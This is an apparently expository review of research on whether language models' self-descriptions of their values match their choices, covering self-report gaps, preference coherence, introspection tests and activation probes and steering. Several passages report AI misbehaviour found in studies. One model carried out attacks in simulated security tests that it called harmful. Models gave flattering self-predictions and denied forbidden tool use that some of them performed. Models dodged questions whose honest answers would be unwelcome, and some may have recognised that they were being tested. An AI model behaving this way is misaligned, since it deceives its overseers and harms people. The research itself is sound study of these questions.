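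Questionnaires written for people might ask about the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about habits in which language models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent and fell into five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a subset of 300.

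Models' self-descriptions barely correlated with human ratings of their behaviour, averaging 0.09 across the five scales (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noisy ratings lower any correlation, but these were reliable enough to allow correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. People also agreed fairly well with the language models that rated the same behaviour (0.51). People rated guardedness most reliably, yet its correlation with self-description was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was the one partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but its interval still includes zero because there were only 25 models.

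Contreras also counted features of the responses, which removes the raters from the comparison altogether.

| Self-reported trait | What Contreras counted | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Words per response | 0.12 | −0.23 to 0.47 |
| Verbosity | Disclaimers | 0.26 | −0.41 to 0.61 |
| Verbosity | Unprompted offers of further help | 0.35 | 0.01 to 0.64 |
| Responsiveness | Density of formatting such as headings and lists | 0.09 | −0.35 to 0.46 |
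| Responsiveness | Exclamation marks per 100 words | −0.41 | −0.68 to 0.03 |

The intervals are too wide to rule out a relationship, but they make a close one unlikely for most of these features. Self-reported verbosity predicts word count poorly, which is striking because measuring the length of an answer requires no interpretation. Contreras suggests that post-training shapes how models describe themselves without making the description match what they do.

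### Why the size of the gap depends on the method

In the invented example, we made the model choose one value from every pair. Mahajan and colleagues also let models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and left those answers out when they computed the rankings. Leaving them out can by itself change the correlation considerably. Suppose our model answers "depends" when we ask it to compare protection with truthfulness or with privacy, and otherwise answers as before. Protection now wins the only comparison that still counts for it, against creativity, and ties with truthfulness for first place. The correlation with the revealed ranking rises from 0.4 to about 0.95, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

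In the real experiment, allowing neutral answers to the direct questions raised the correlation across models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. Mahajan and colleagues think that forced answers mix firm preferences with arbitrary ones, and that leaving out the neutral answers removes the arbitrary ones. This is plausible, but it also means that a model can score higher by giving fewer definite answers. Our invented model chose protection over privacy in eight dilemmas out of ten, so "depends" was not very informative about what it would do. The real models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the direct questions.

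Mahajan and colleagues then allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas. The revealed ranking rested on the few choices that weren't neutral, so the low correlation doesn't mean that the models acted against their stated values.

Which version is more informative depends on what the model will be doing. An agent that has to act before anyone can reply must in effect make a forced choice, while one that can consult its user has something like the neutral option. Whether more capable models describe themselves better also depends on the procedure. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable ones tended to show a closer match between words and choices when only the direct questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58).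 There was no clear relationship when both parts forced a choice or when both allowed neutral answers.

A model's stated values also depend on the form of the question. Contreras wrote some items as direct statements and others as short scenarios about the same habits, and the models' rankings on the two kinds were unrelated. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of extracting a model's values: reading the probabilities of answer tokens, measuring the probability the model assigns to whole sentences, and letting it write an answer. All three gave quite different results after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning, and all three correlated only weakly with the actions that models preferred. A weak correlation is to be expected if a model's stated values change when the answer options are reformatted.

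The choice of judge can also change the result. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions in Contreras's study correlated 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. If only language models had been judges, the self-descriptions would have seemed fairly accurate. The difference is barely statistically significant, though, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether reminding models of their stated values would close the gap. They put each model's own ranking into its system prompt and presented the dilemmas again. A few models' choices moved closer to the ranking, but many moved further away, and the Claude models consistently did worse. In an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, prompting improved the match by about 23% for three values but only about 4% for six. A ranking of 16 abstract words may give too little guidance in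 a particular dilemma, where it is often unclear which action is more respectful or more just. This result therefore doesn't show whether the models were unable to follow their stated rankings or just couldn't work out what the rankings implied.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also question whether choices in dilemmas are revealed preferences. A model choosing what to do about an imaginary runaway trolley faces no consequences, they argue, so its choice is another kind of statement. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the chosen one. The models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. A test that asks models how to answer a hard question honestly would miss this avoidance,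 because it happens earlier, when the model chooses which question to take.

What a model says about an act can also differ from what it does when given the chance to act. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in simulated replays of a security test, even where it said, when asked directly, that the attacks would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. While acting, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, so the mismatch may involve its beliefs about the situation as well as its values.

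### Whether there is a stable preference to describe

A low correlation between a model's stated values and its choices may result from inconsistent choices rather than poor self-description. If the choices follow no stable pattern, no ranking the model could state would be accurate.

Economists usually check for such a pattern by looking for cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Models often do well on this test. Buchanan and Foster found almost no cycles in choices between investment portfolios. The models they tested scored between 0.957 and 1 for transitivity, where 1 means no cycles, though some favoured the option in a particular position when two options were nearly identical. Wang and colleagues found that in task choices, cycles became rarer and preferences stronger as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues had reported the same trend for stated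 preferences in 2025, and concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, think this conclusion goes too far, because it is fairly easy to fit a ranking to a fixed list of options. They test whether the preferences carry over to new options that differ in a predictable way. They took 100 outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. For "A human is happy for ten minutes", the versions ranged from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness the person had ever felt. Models then chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers ordinary happiness to some alternative, it should also prefer intense happiness to that alternative, so the chance of choosing the outcome should never fall as the outcome improves.

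According to a summary of *Incoherent Values?*, models picked the better of two rungs on a ladder of increasingly good outcomes 97.3% of the time. But when they compared each rung with a fixed alternative, their likelihood of choosing the rung rose or held steady throughout only 59.5% of the sequences. One version of GLM-4.5 became less likely to choose human happiness over saving an alligator's life at two points where the amount of happiness increased.

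A single small dip is enough to fail this test, but a model that always picked the first option would pass, because the experimenters showed each pair equally often in both orders and every rung would win half the time. A score alone therefore doesn't show how strongly a model's choices respond to value. Differences between settings of the same model are more informative. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time when it answered immediately and 59% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better in both settings, at 54% and 74%, so coherence did not simply increase with size in this family.

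Wang and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues can both be right, because a model may rank a fixed set of tasks without cycles and still respond erratically when someone varies one of the options. The ladder test may be more relevant for judging value reports, since people usually want to use these reports for situations that nobody has tested.

A model's choices may also be inconsistent because it draws on several preference rankings, each consistent on its own. Suppose it uses three rankings equally often: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the model's most frequent choices form a cycle. The same thing can happen when a group of voters decides by majority.

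Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models make repeated choices about jokes, moral dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one person or another, city populations, and the half-lives of isotopes. In the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain how large such inconsistencies were, even when the prompt and the order of the options were fixed. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings, with the model drawing one at random for each choice, often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

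The number of rankings varied by model and by subject. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, and GPT-OSS 20B needed almost four for the moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb conflicting values from the many people who wrote their training text. But predicting some models' answers about which isotope lasts longer also took about four rankings, which conflicting values can't explain. Those rankings might reflect different ways of guessing. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and their method doesn't look for these inside the network.

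If a model has several rankings, it could describe them accurately only by giving the odds of each choice, for instance that it would usually spare the executive but sometimes the athlete. A questionnaire that asks for one answer doesn't allow this, so even a model that correctly names its most common preference will sometimes choose differently later.

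## Whether the description is about this model or about AI assistants in general

A model can describe itself correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. Chat assistants tend to be polite, to refuse dangerous requests and to give way too easily when users insist, and people have written a lot about these habits. A model that has learned from such writing can say "I sometimes give way when a user insists" and will usually be right, but someone who had never used that model could say the same about it.

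Researchers test whether a model's self-description contains more than general knowledge about AI assistants by comparing it with what an outsider would say given the same information. If the outsider's description is equally accurate, the model's accuracy is no evidence that it has privileged access to its own values.

### Outside observers in psychology

Psychologists first made this comparison with people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. Shoppers who judged garments laid out in a row chose the rightmost four times as often as the leftmost, but they said they had chosen for the fabric and denied that position mattered. In another experiment, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the view they had argued for, then reported that they had held it a week earlier.

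Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about their reasons by applying a theory of what usually causes what. When the cause they find plausible happens to be the real one, their answer is correct by coincidence. The main evidence came from comparing participants with outside observers. In one experiment, memorising certain words changed people's answers to later questions. The participants guessed which words had affected them, and outsiders guessed which words would. The two sets of guesses agreed closely, but the outsiders' guesses bore no relation to the real effects. This suggests that both groups used the same theory, though it leaves open what happens when people describe themselves accurately.

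In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices between homes or between movies, each with nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. For the average participant, the correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of movies. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy described the weights less accurately than the participant did. People seem to know something about their own preferences that an observer who has seen all their choices doesn't.

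### The same test on language models

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' self-descriptions with several kinds of outside prediction on nine evaluations. Eight measure conduct: discriminating between applicants, giving in to mistaken users, picking wrong answers that earn more points, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's booking rules, passing customers to human staff, and committing harmful acts such as blackmail when the model's goals are threatened. The ninth measures accuracy on exam questions. The 12 models were six smaller ones plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with these last three counted twice because the researchers ran them with and without reasoning.

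Each evaluation has several conditions. In the one about mistaken users, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user insists on a different one. The model predicts this rate for every subject, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A high score means the model tends to predict higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often. If it predicts the same rate for every subject, it scores zero.

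With only 20 questions per subject, the measured rates are rough estimates. Blandfort and Pawar therefore calculated a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation, which is the expected correlation for a perfect predictor. They excluded cases where the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to predict, because a low score there would not measure self-knowledge.

They also estimated how much of the predictable variation was specific to each model. If *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling, the specific share is 1 − (*r*/*c*)². With *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.9, for example, it is about 0.21. The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models do badly on the same subjects, but about 0.97 for breaking airline rules. Exam accuracy therefore left little room to detect self-knowledge, while rule-breaking left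 plenty.

The 15 prediction methods varied in how much information the predictor received and whom the question was about. The most important control replaced "you" with "capable AI agents in general" and left the rest of the question unchanged.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Prediction from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of their self-reports) |
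| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of their answers about themselves) |

Models given only a description could predict almost nothing about their own behavior. Giving them the exact items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about AI agents in general. The interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to +0.03, so asking about the model itself had at most a very small advantage.

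The 0.35 in the last row comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time. These correlated 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of 0.02. The self-advantage was similar when the question was about AI agents in general. During development, it had seemed to be concentrated in exam accuracy and forbidden tool use, but this pattern did not reappear in the held-out data.

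Models were also no better at using their own records than other models' records. When each smaller model read the measured rates of all the smaller models and predicted the missing ones, the correlation was 0.24 for its own record and 0.25 for the others'.

The most accurate method used only the average measured behaviour of other models, and it reached 0.53. Self-predictions from the exact items added a little to this average, with a partial correlation of 0.12, mainly on discrimination and on giving in to users. That addition may reflect some self-knowledge, or general knowledge about the items that this particular group's average missed.

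In a further check, models saw exam questions and predicted how another named model would do on them. Their predictions fit their own results (0.28) better than that model's (0.21). Blandfort and Pawar think reading a question starts the same processing as answering it, and that this affects the prediction whichever model it is about. If so, a model could use information about itself without identifying it as such. This check used the development data, so the pattern may not be stable.

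### A flattering shift

Models consistently described themselves more favorably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, but they had correctly predicted in advance that self-reports would understate the measured rates.

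In a separate check of the wording, 72% of the smaller models' answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar read the zeros as statements of policy ("I would not") rather than estimates of frequency. This resembles Moran's distinction between avowing an attitude and describing oneself. But behavior also has to match an avowal, and in many of these cases it did not. Asked how often they would use forbidden tools under pressure, all 12 models denied it in every condition, yet some did use them. GPT-5.5 never used them in the held-out conditions, so its denial was true there, but because other models gave the same denial falsely, it was only incidentally correct in Nisbett and Wilson's terms.

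Telling a model exactly what the test counted could make its answers less informative. One Gemini model predicted that it would take the higher-scoring option 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to zero when the prompt described that choice as picking a wrong answer for points.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones, though the interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so there could still be a modest improvement. Across all 12 models, those with higher exam scores tended to give more accurate self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but 12 models are too few to establish a trend. When reasoning improved a model's predictions about itself, it also improved its predictions about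 others.

The results are hardest to interpret for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools. "The exact items" include everything the model will see in a single-question test, but only the opening of an agentic task. The rest depends on the user, the tools and the model's own earlier steps, so a prediction may be poor only because long interactions are hard to forecast. The airline evaluations left the most room for self-knowledge, but they were among the least suited to detecting it because they were agentic and had only seven held-out conditions each.

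Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain agentic tests, which left no variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether these models were well behaved or had recognised the test. The correlations measure whether a model knows how its conduct varies between situations, but a model might know that it is more cautious than most without knowing where its caution is greatest. Contreras's comparison across models gives more direct evidence on whether models know how they compare with others, and it found little such knowledge.

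### An earlier result in favour of self-knowledge

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had reached a more favourable conclusion with a different design. They fine-tuned a model to answer questions about its own hypothetical outputs, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model predicted its own behaviour on new tasks better than the second model did, its predictions seemed to draw on something other than those shared facts.

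Each model predicted its own outputs better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B was right about its own outputs 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama's 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the advantage did not simply come from one model being more capable. A shortage of examples does not explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% as it was given more.

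In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Self-reports grounded in the model itself should shift in this way when its behaviour changes.

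Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. If asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it would internally compute "Fuji" and then output "u". This would explain why the trained models could not predict the length of their replies or the main character of a story they would write, since a model probably can't compute a long output in a single internal step. It would also make the method less useful, because one could run the model on the prompt and read the output instead.

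The advantage also disappeared for a habit closer to a value. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar, who had only narrow success in fine-tuning self-knowledge into models, offer a possible reason. A model computes a single answer in one pass through the network, where a report could draw on it, but how often the model does something across many situations may not be represented in any single pass.

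### Whether similarity explains the advantage

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that a model could predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because no other model is as similar to it. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two were trained differently, and a model more similar to Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

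The researchers tested this idea on 21 open models without fine-tuning them. For pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one, they measured each model's preference directly by comparing the probabilities it gave the two sentences. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

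If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match them better than we would expect from its similarity to other models. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, and the match with its own probabilities fitted this trend or fell slightly below it. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, even for random strings of words that have no correct continuation.

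If a model predicts itself no better than a nearly identical model does, that is weak evidence by itself, because almost everything true of one is true of the other. But the self-prediction advantage was also missing in comparisons with less similar models, once the analysis accounted for similarity. A bigger difficulty is that Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly before receiving training that Song and colleagues' models did not get. The earlier experiment therefore did not rule out similarity as an explanation, but we don't know whether it is the right one.

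A model's predictions about itself can be grounded in its own weights even if it resembles other models. If the same weights produce both the behaviour and the prediction, changing them can change both, as happened to GPT-4o. Lindsey accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think it shows that they are explicitly aware of how they process information.

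Later comparisons have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each learned to predict the effects on the other's answers as well as the other did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own behaviour, and concluded that general capability mattered at least as much.

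On the other side, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones. But the outside models came from different families, so similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained might account for this too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models have an advantage in describing their own internal processing, which is different from describing a general habit.

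### Whether introspection requires privileged access

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan require only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process connect the state to the report. They follow philosophers who think people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behavior.

Their example is the sampling temperature, the randomness setting that Gemini 1.0 Pro judged from its earlier replies. In another version of that test, they first asked the model to write a sentence about elephants. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Both answers met the definition because they were correct and depended on the temperature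 through its effect on the sentence.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this criterion is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The patient can correctly say "I have a fever", and a causal chain connects the fever to the statement, but reading a thermometer isn't introspection. The paper proposes that a process counts as introspection only if it reveals an internal state more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Anyone can read the sentence about elephants, so the model's judgment doesn't qualify.

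They also tested how accurately the models judged temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, and judged whether the temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. In a second study, the models' judgments were no better than chance, and no more accurate for their own temperature than for other models'.

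These results count against Comșa and Shanahan's temperature example more than against their definition. The definition requires accuracy, and they say their examples illustrate a concept rather than measure how often models are right, so they could agree that most temperature judgments fail their own test. They would still disagree with Song and colleagues about a model that reliably inferred its temperature from its text, because an outsider could make the same inference. Comșa and Shanahan note that a model could do this reasoning in a hidden monologue. For Song and colleagues, that would make no difference, since an outsider could still prompt the model for a sample and judge the temperature from it.

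The stricter definition of privileged access matters most to people who have other ways to learn a model's values. A user who can't test the model on hundreds of dilemmas may still benefit from a report that tracks changes in the model, even if an observer could have produced it. A developer who can measure the model's choices, or ask another model about them, gains little from such a report. The developer would gain more if the model could state in one sentence a preference that researchers could otherwise find only by training probes on its activations. To meet the stricter definition, the model must report the preference more reliably than an outsider could discover it with the same amount of computation, but the preference doesn't have to be hidden from outsiders.

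## What inside the network carries a preference

Comparing a model with outside observers shows how much it knows about its own preferences, but finding out what those preferences rest on requires examining the network. In 2026, researchers found a direction in one model's activations that predicts which tasks the model will choose, and steering along it can reverse the choice. To decide whether this direction is the basis of a preference, we need to know what could serve as a basis and how to recognize one.

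### Candidates and tests

Suppose a model prefers writing stories to writing phishing emails. Besides the weights and the prompt, this preference could rest on a direction in the activations, if the network represents some requests as more attractive than others. It could also rest on the persona, if the model has the preference as the default Assistant but not when playing a villain.

These candidates overlap, because the weights and the prompt together determine the activations. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) points out that a simple LoRA adapter can learn to add one fixed vector to the residual stream every time the network runs. If that vector lies along a direction the network already uses, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering, and saying that a preference is in the weights describes the same basis as saying that it is a direction. A persona may also be a combination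 of directions. In the role-playing experiment by Lu and colleagues, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles in Gemma 2, while it took 19 in Llama 3.3.

Three tests can show that a direction is at least part of a preference's basis. It should predict the model's choices, including choices researchers didn't use to find it. It should change when the preference changes, even if the task stays the same, and altering it should alter the choice. A direction that only encodes "this is about mathematics" would predict the choices of a model that prefers mathematics, but it wouldn't change if a prompt reversed that preference. A direction that only records a choice the network has already made would change with the preference, but altering it wouldn't affect the choice.

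Philosophers have proposed similar standards for other kinds of representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) discusses Harding's criteria for when activations represent a linguistic property: they must carry information about the property, the network must use them, and they must be capable of misrepresenting the property. The first two criteria closely match the tests of prediction and alteration.

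### Turning choices into utilities

To look for a preference in the activations, researchers first need a number for how strongly the model prefers each option. The usual method comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper presented models with two outcomes at a time, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. It asked about each pair in both orders.

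They then assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model chooses *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. Fitting these numbers to the observed choices works much as it does for the Bradley–Terry model, but the variances also allow the model's liking for some outcomes to be less settled than for others.

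Utilities fitted this way predict further choices of the same kind well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that they predicted 94% of new choices on average across seven recent models, and at least 88% for every model and subject, but it also reports a gap between models' utilities and their behavior. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and even the largest models gave their highest-utility answer only a little over 60% of the time. A fitted utility therefore summarizes how a model chooses between pairs, and may not predict everything else it does.

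### A direction that predicts choices

Mazeika and colleagues had already trained probes that predicted utilities from activations, and these worked better in larger models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) applied all three tests in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They used 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed a model two tasks at a time, let it choose which to complete, and fitted a utility to each task from its choices.

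They then recorded the model's activations at the end of each task prompt and trained a linear probe,

*μ̂* = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the vector of activations, *μ̂* is the predicted utility, and training sets the vector *w* and the number *b*. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so the prediction rises as the activations move along *w*. Gilg and colleagues call *w* the preference vector. They trained it on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to adjust the training and kept 1,000 for the final test.

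On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated 0.87 with the fitted utilities for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. To test whether the probe had learned only which topics a model likes, Gilg and colleagues held out one of 14 topics at a time and predicted the utilities of its tasks. The correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

A more demanding control used a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into a vector summarizing its content. A probe trained on that vector had information about a task's content but not about the chat model's reaction to it. This probe predicted the utilities less well than probes trained on the chat models' own activations, especially on topics absent from training. It still predicted them fairly well, as expected if a model's preferences depend largely on the content of the task.

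The vector may represent how good or bad something is in general, not just a liking for tasks. Without further training, true statements also scored higher on it than false ones, by an average of 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and about 1.3 on Qwen.

### Whether the direction follows a changed preference

In the simplest test of whether the probe tracked changes in preference, Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt. Changes in the probe's scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the models' choices on the affected tasks. The scores also tracked the choices when the task was a mathematics problem about cheese, where the instruction did not specify how much the cheese should matter.

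The researchers also wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt, then changed one sentence, for example from finding talks on AI fascinating to finding them dull. Among 50 tasks, the probe's score changed most for the task that matched the edited sentence in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. The tasks were the same in both versions, so a probe that measured only their content could not have produced these changes.

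The most striking change came from a persona called Damien Kross, whose prompt says that he enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each, and supplied replies that carried the requests out. The score from Gemma's activations at the end of the reply was 4.52 lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones when Gemma was the default Assistant, but 1.15 higher when it was Kross.

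The text encoder received the same conversations, including the persona prompt, and its difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 without changing sign. Gemma's flip therefore probably reflects more than the presence of an evil character in the text. But the sign flipped only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the activations at the end of the reply. When they took them at the end of the user's request, or used Qwen, the difference shrank but kept its sign.

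### Whether altering the direction alters the choice

In the steering test, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma two tasks to choose between, added the preference vector to the activations over the words of one task, and subtracted it from the activations over the words of the other. At the strongest setting they report, where the added vector was about 6% of the usual size of the activations, the probability that Gemma chose a given task rose from about 0.01 when they steered against it to about 0.99 when they steered toward it. Steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

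They chose that maximum strength after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large does not depend on choosing the strength precisely. Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering against one worked much better than steering in favor of one, perhaps because the model's preference for most harmless tasks was already near its maximum.

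The same method failed on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering moved the choice probability by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma at the same strength, and much stronger steering did not help. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and this may make it harder to steer. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, so accurate prediction alone is poor evidence that a direction controls the model's choices.

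Even in Gemma, choices don't rest only on the preference direction. Adding to the activations along this direction is enough to change a choice, but when Gilg and colleagues deleted it, the model still made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, with as few as 75% staying the same. Their explanation is that the information needed for a choice is spread over many directions, so the network can do without this one. Removing one direction from a space of more than 5,000 dimensions may also be too small a change to have much effect.

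### Where in the network the choice forms

Steering works best at layer 23 of Gemma and has little effect outside layers 17 to 26, whereas the probe generalizes best at layer 32. Another experiment suggests that the best layers differ because they belong to successive steps, not because the probe detects a by-product of the choice.

Gilg and colleagues presented the same two tasks in both orders, then copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the run on the other. Because the order was reversed, a copied preference for the second task, for example, would now favor the other task. Copying at any single layer from 28 to 34 changed the choice more than half the time, while copying at layer 24 or earlier, or at layer 35 or later, had almost no effect. The network seems to evaluate each task while processing its words, gather the result at the end of the prompt, and use it before layer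 35. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The copied activations carried information about both the task and its position (for example, that it was the second one). When the researchers replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the copied activations still changed the choice 31% of the time, compared with 84% when the tasks were the same.

The preference vector seems to carry the result of an evaluation rather than the reasons for it. The imagined Model A, for example, values a gamble at its average payment minus a penalty for variation. A probe like this one might recover the final score of 7.5 without revealing that there was a penalty. To find the basis of the model's caution, researchers would have to trace how the network arrived at the score.

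### Whose preference the direction carries

The vector comes from the choices of the default Assistant, so it might represent only what the Assistant likes. Gilg and colleagues tested this with six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil persona named Damien Kross. The vector's predictions for the evil persona correlated +0.24 with that persona's own utilities, while the Assistant's utilities correlated −0.15 with them. If the vector represented only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have been about as bad as the Assistant's utilities. For every pair of the seven personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity between their preferences would explain.

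Steering with the Assistant's vector also changed the choices of all six personas, moving the average choice probability from about 0.05 to 0.95. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, which suggests that the vector does more than increase obedience to the persona prompt. In open conversation, steering upward made the evil persona more evil but did not make the Assistant evil at all.

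Beckmann and Butlin, who both worked on the probing study, conclude that the probe tracks what the current persona prefers, not what the model prefers independently of any persona. On this view, the personas share a scale but rank different things highest on it. That would explain how one network can support both the Assistant's preferences and a villain's without storing each set separately.

The overlap between personas is only partial, though. A correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the evil persona's preferences unexplained. When a probe was trained on one of the six other personas and tested while Gemma played another of the six, its predictions correlated 0.67 on average with the preferences of the persona it was trained on, and only 0.43 with those of the persona Gemma was playing. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, improved the transfer to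 new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

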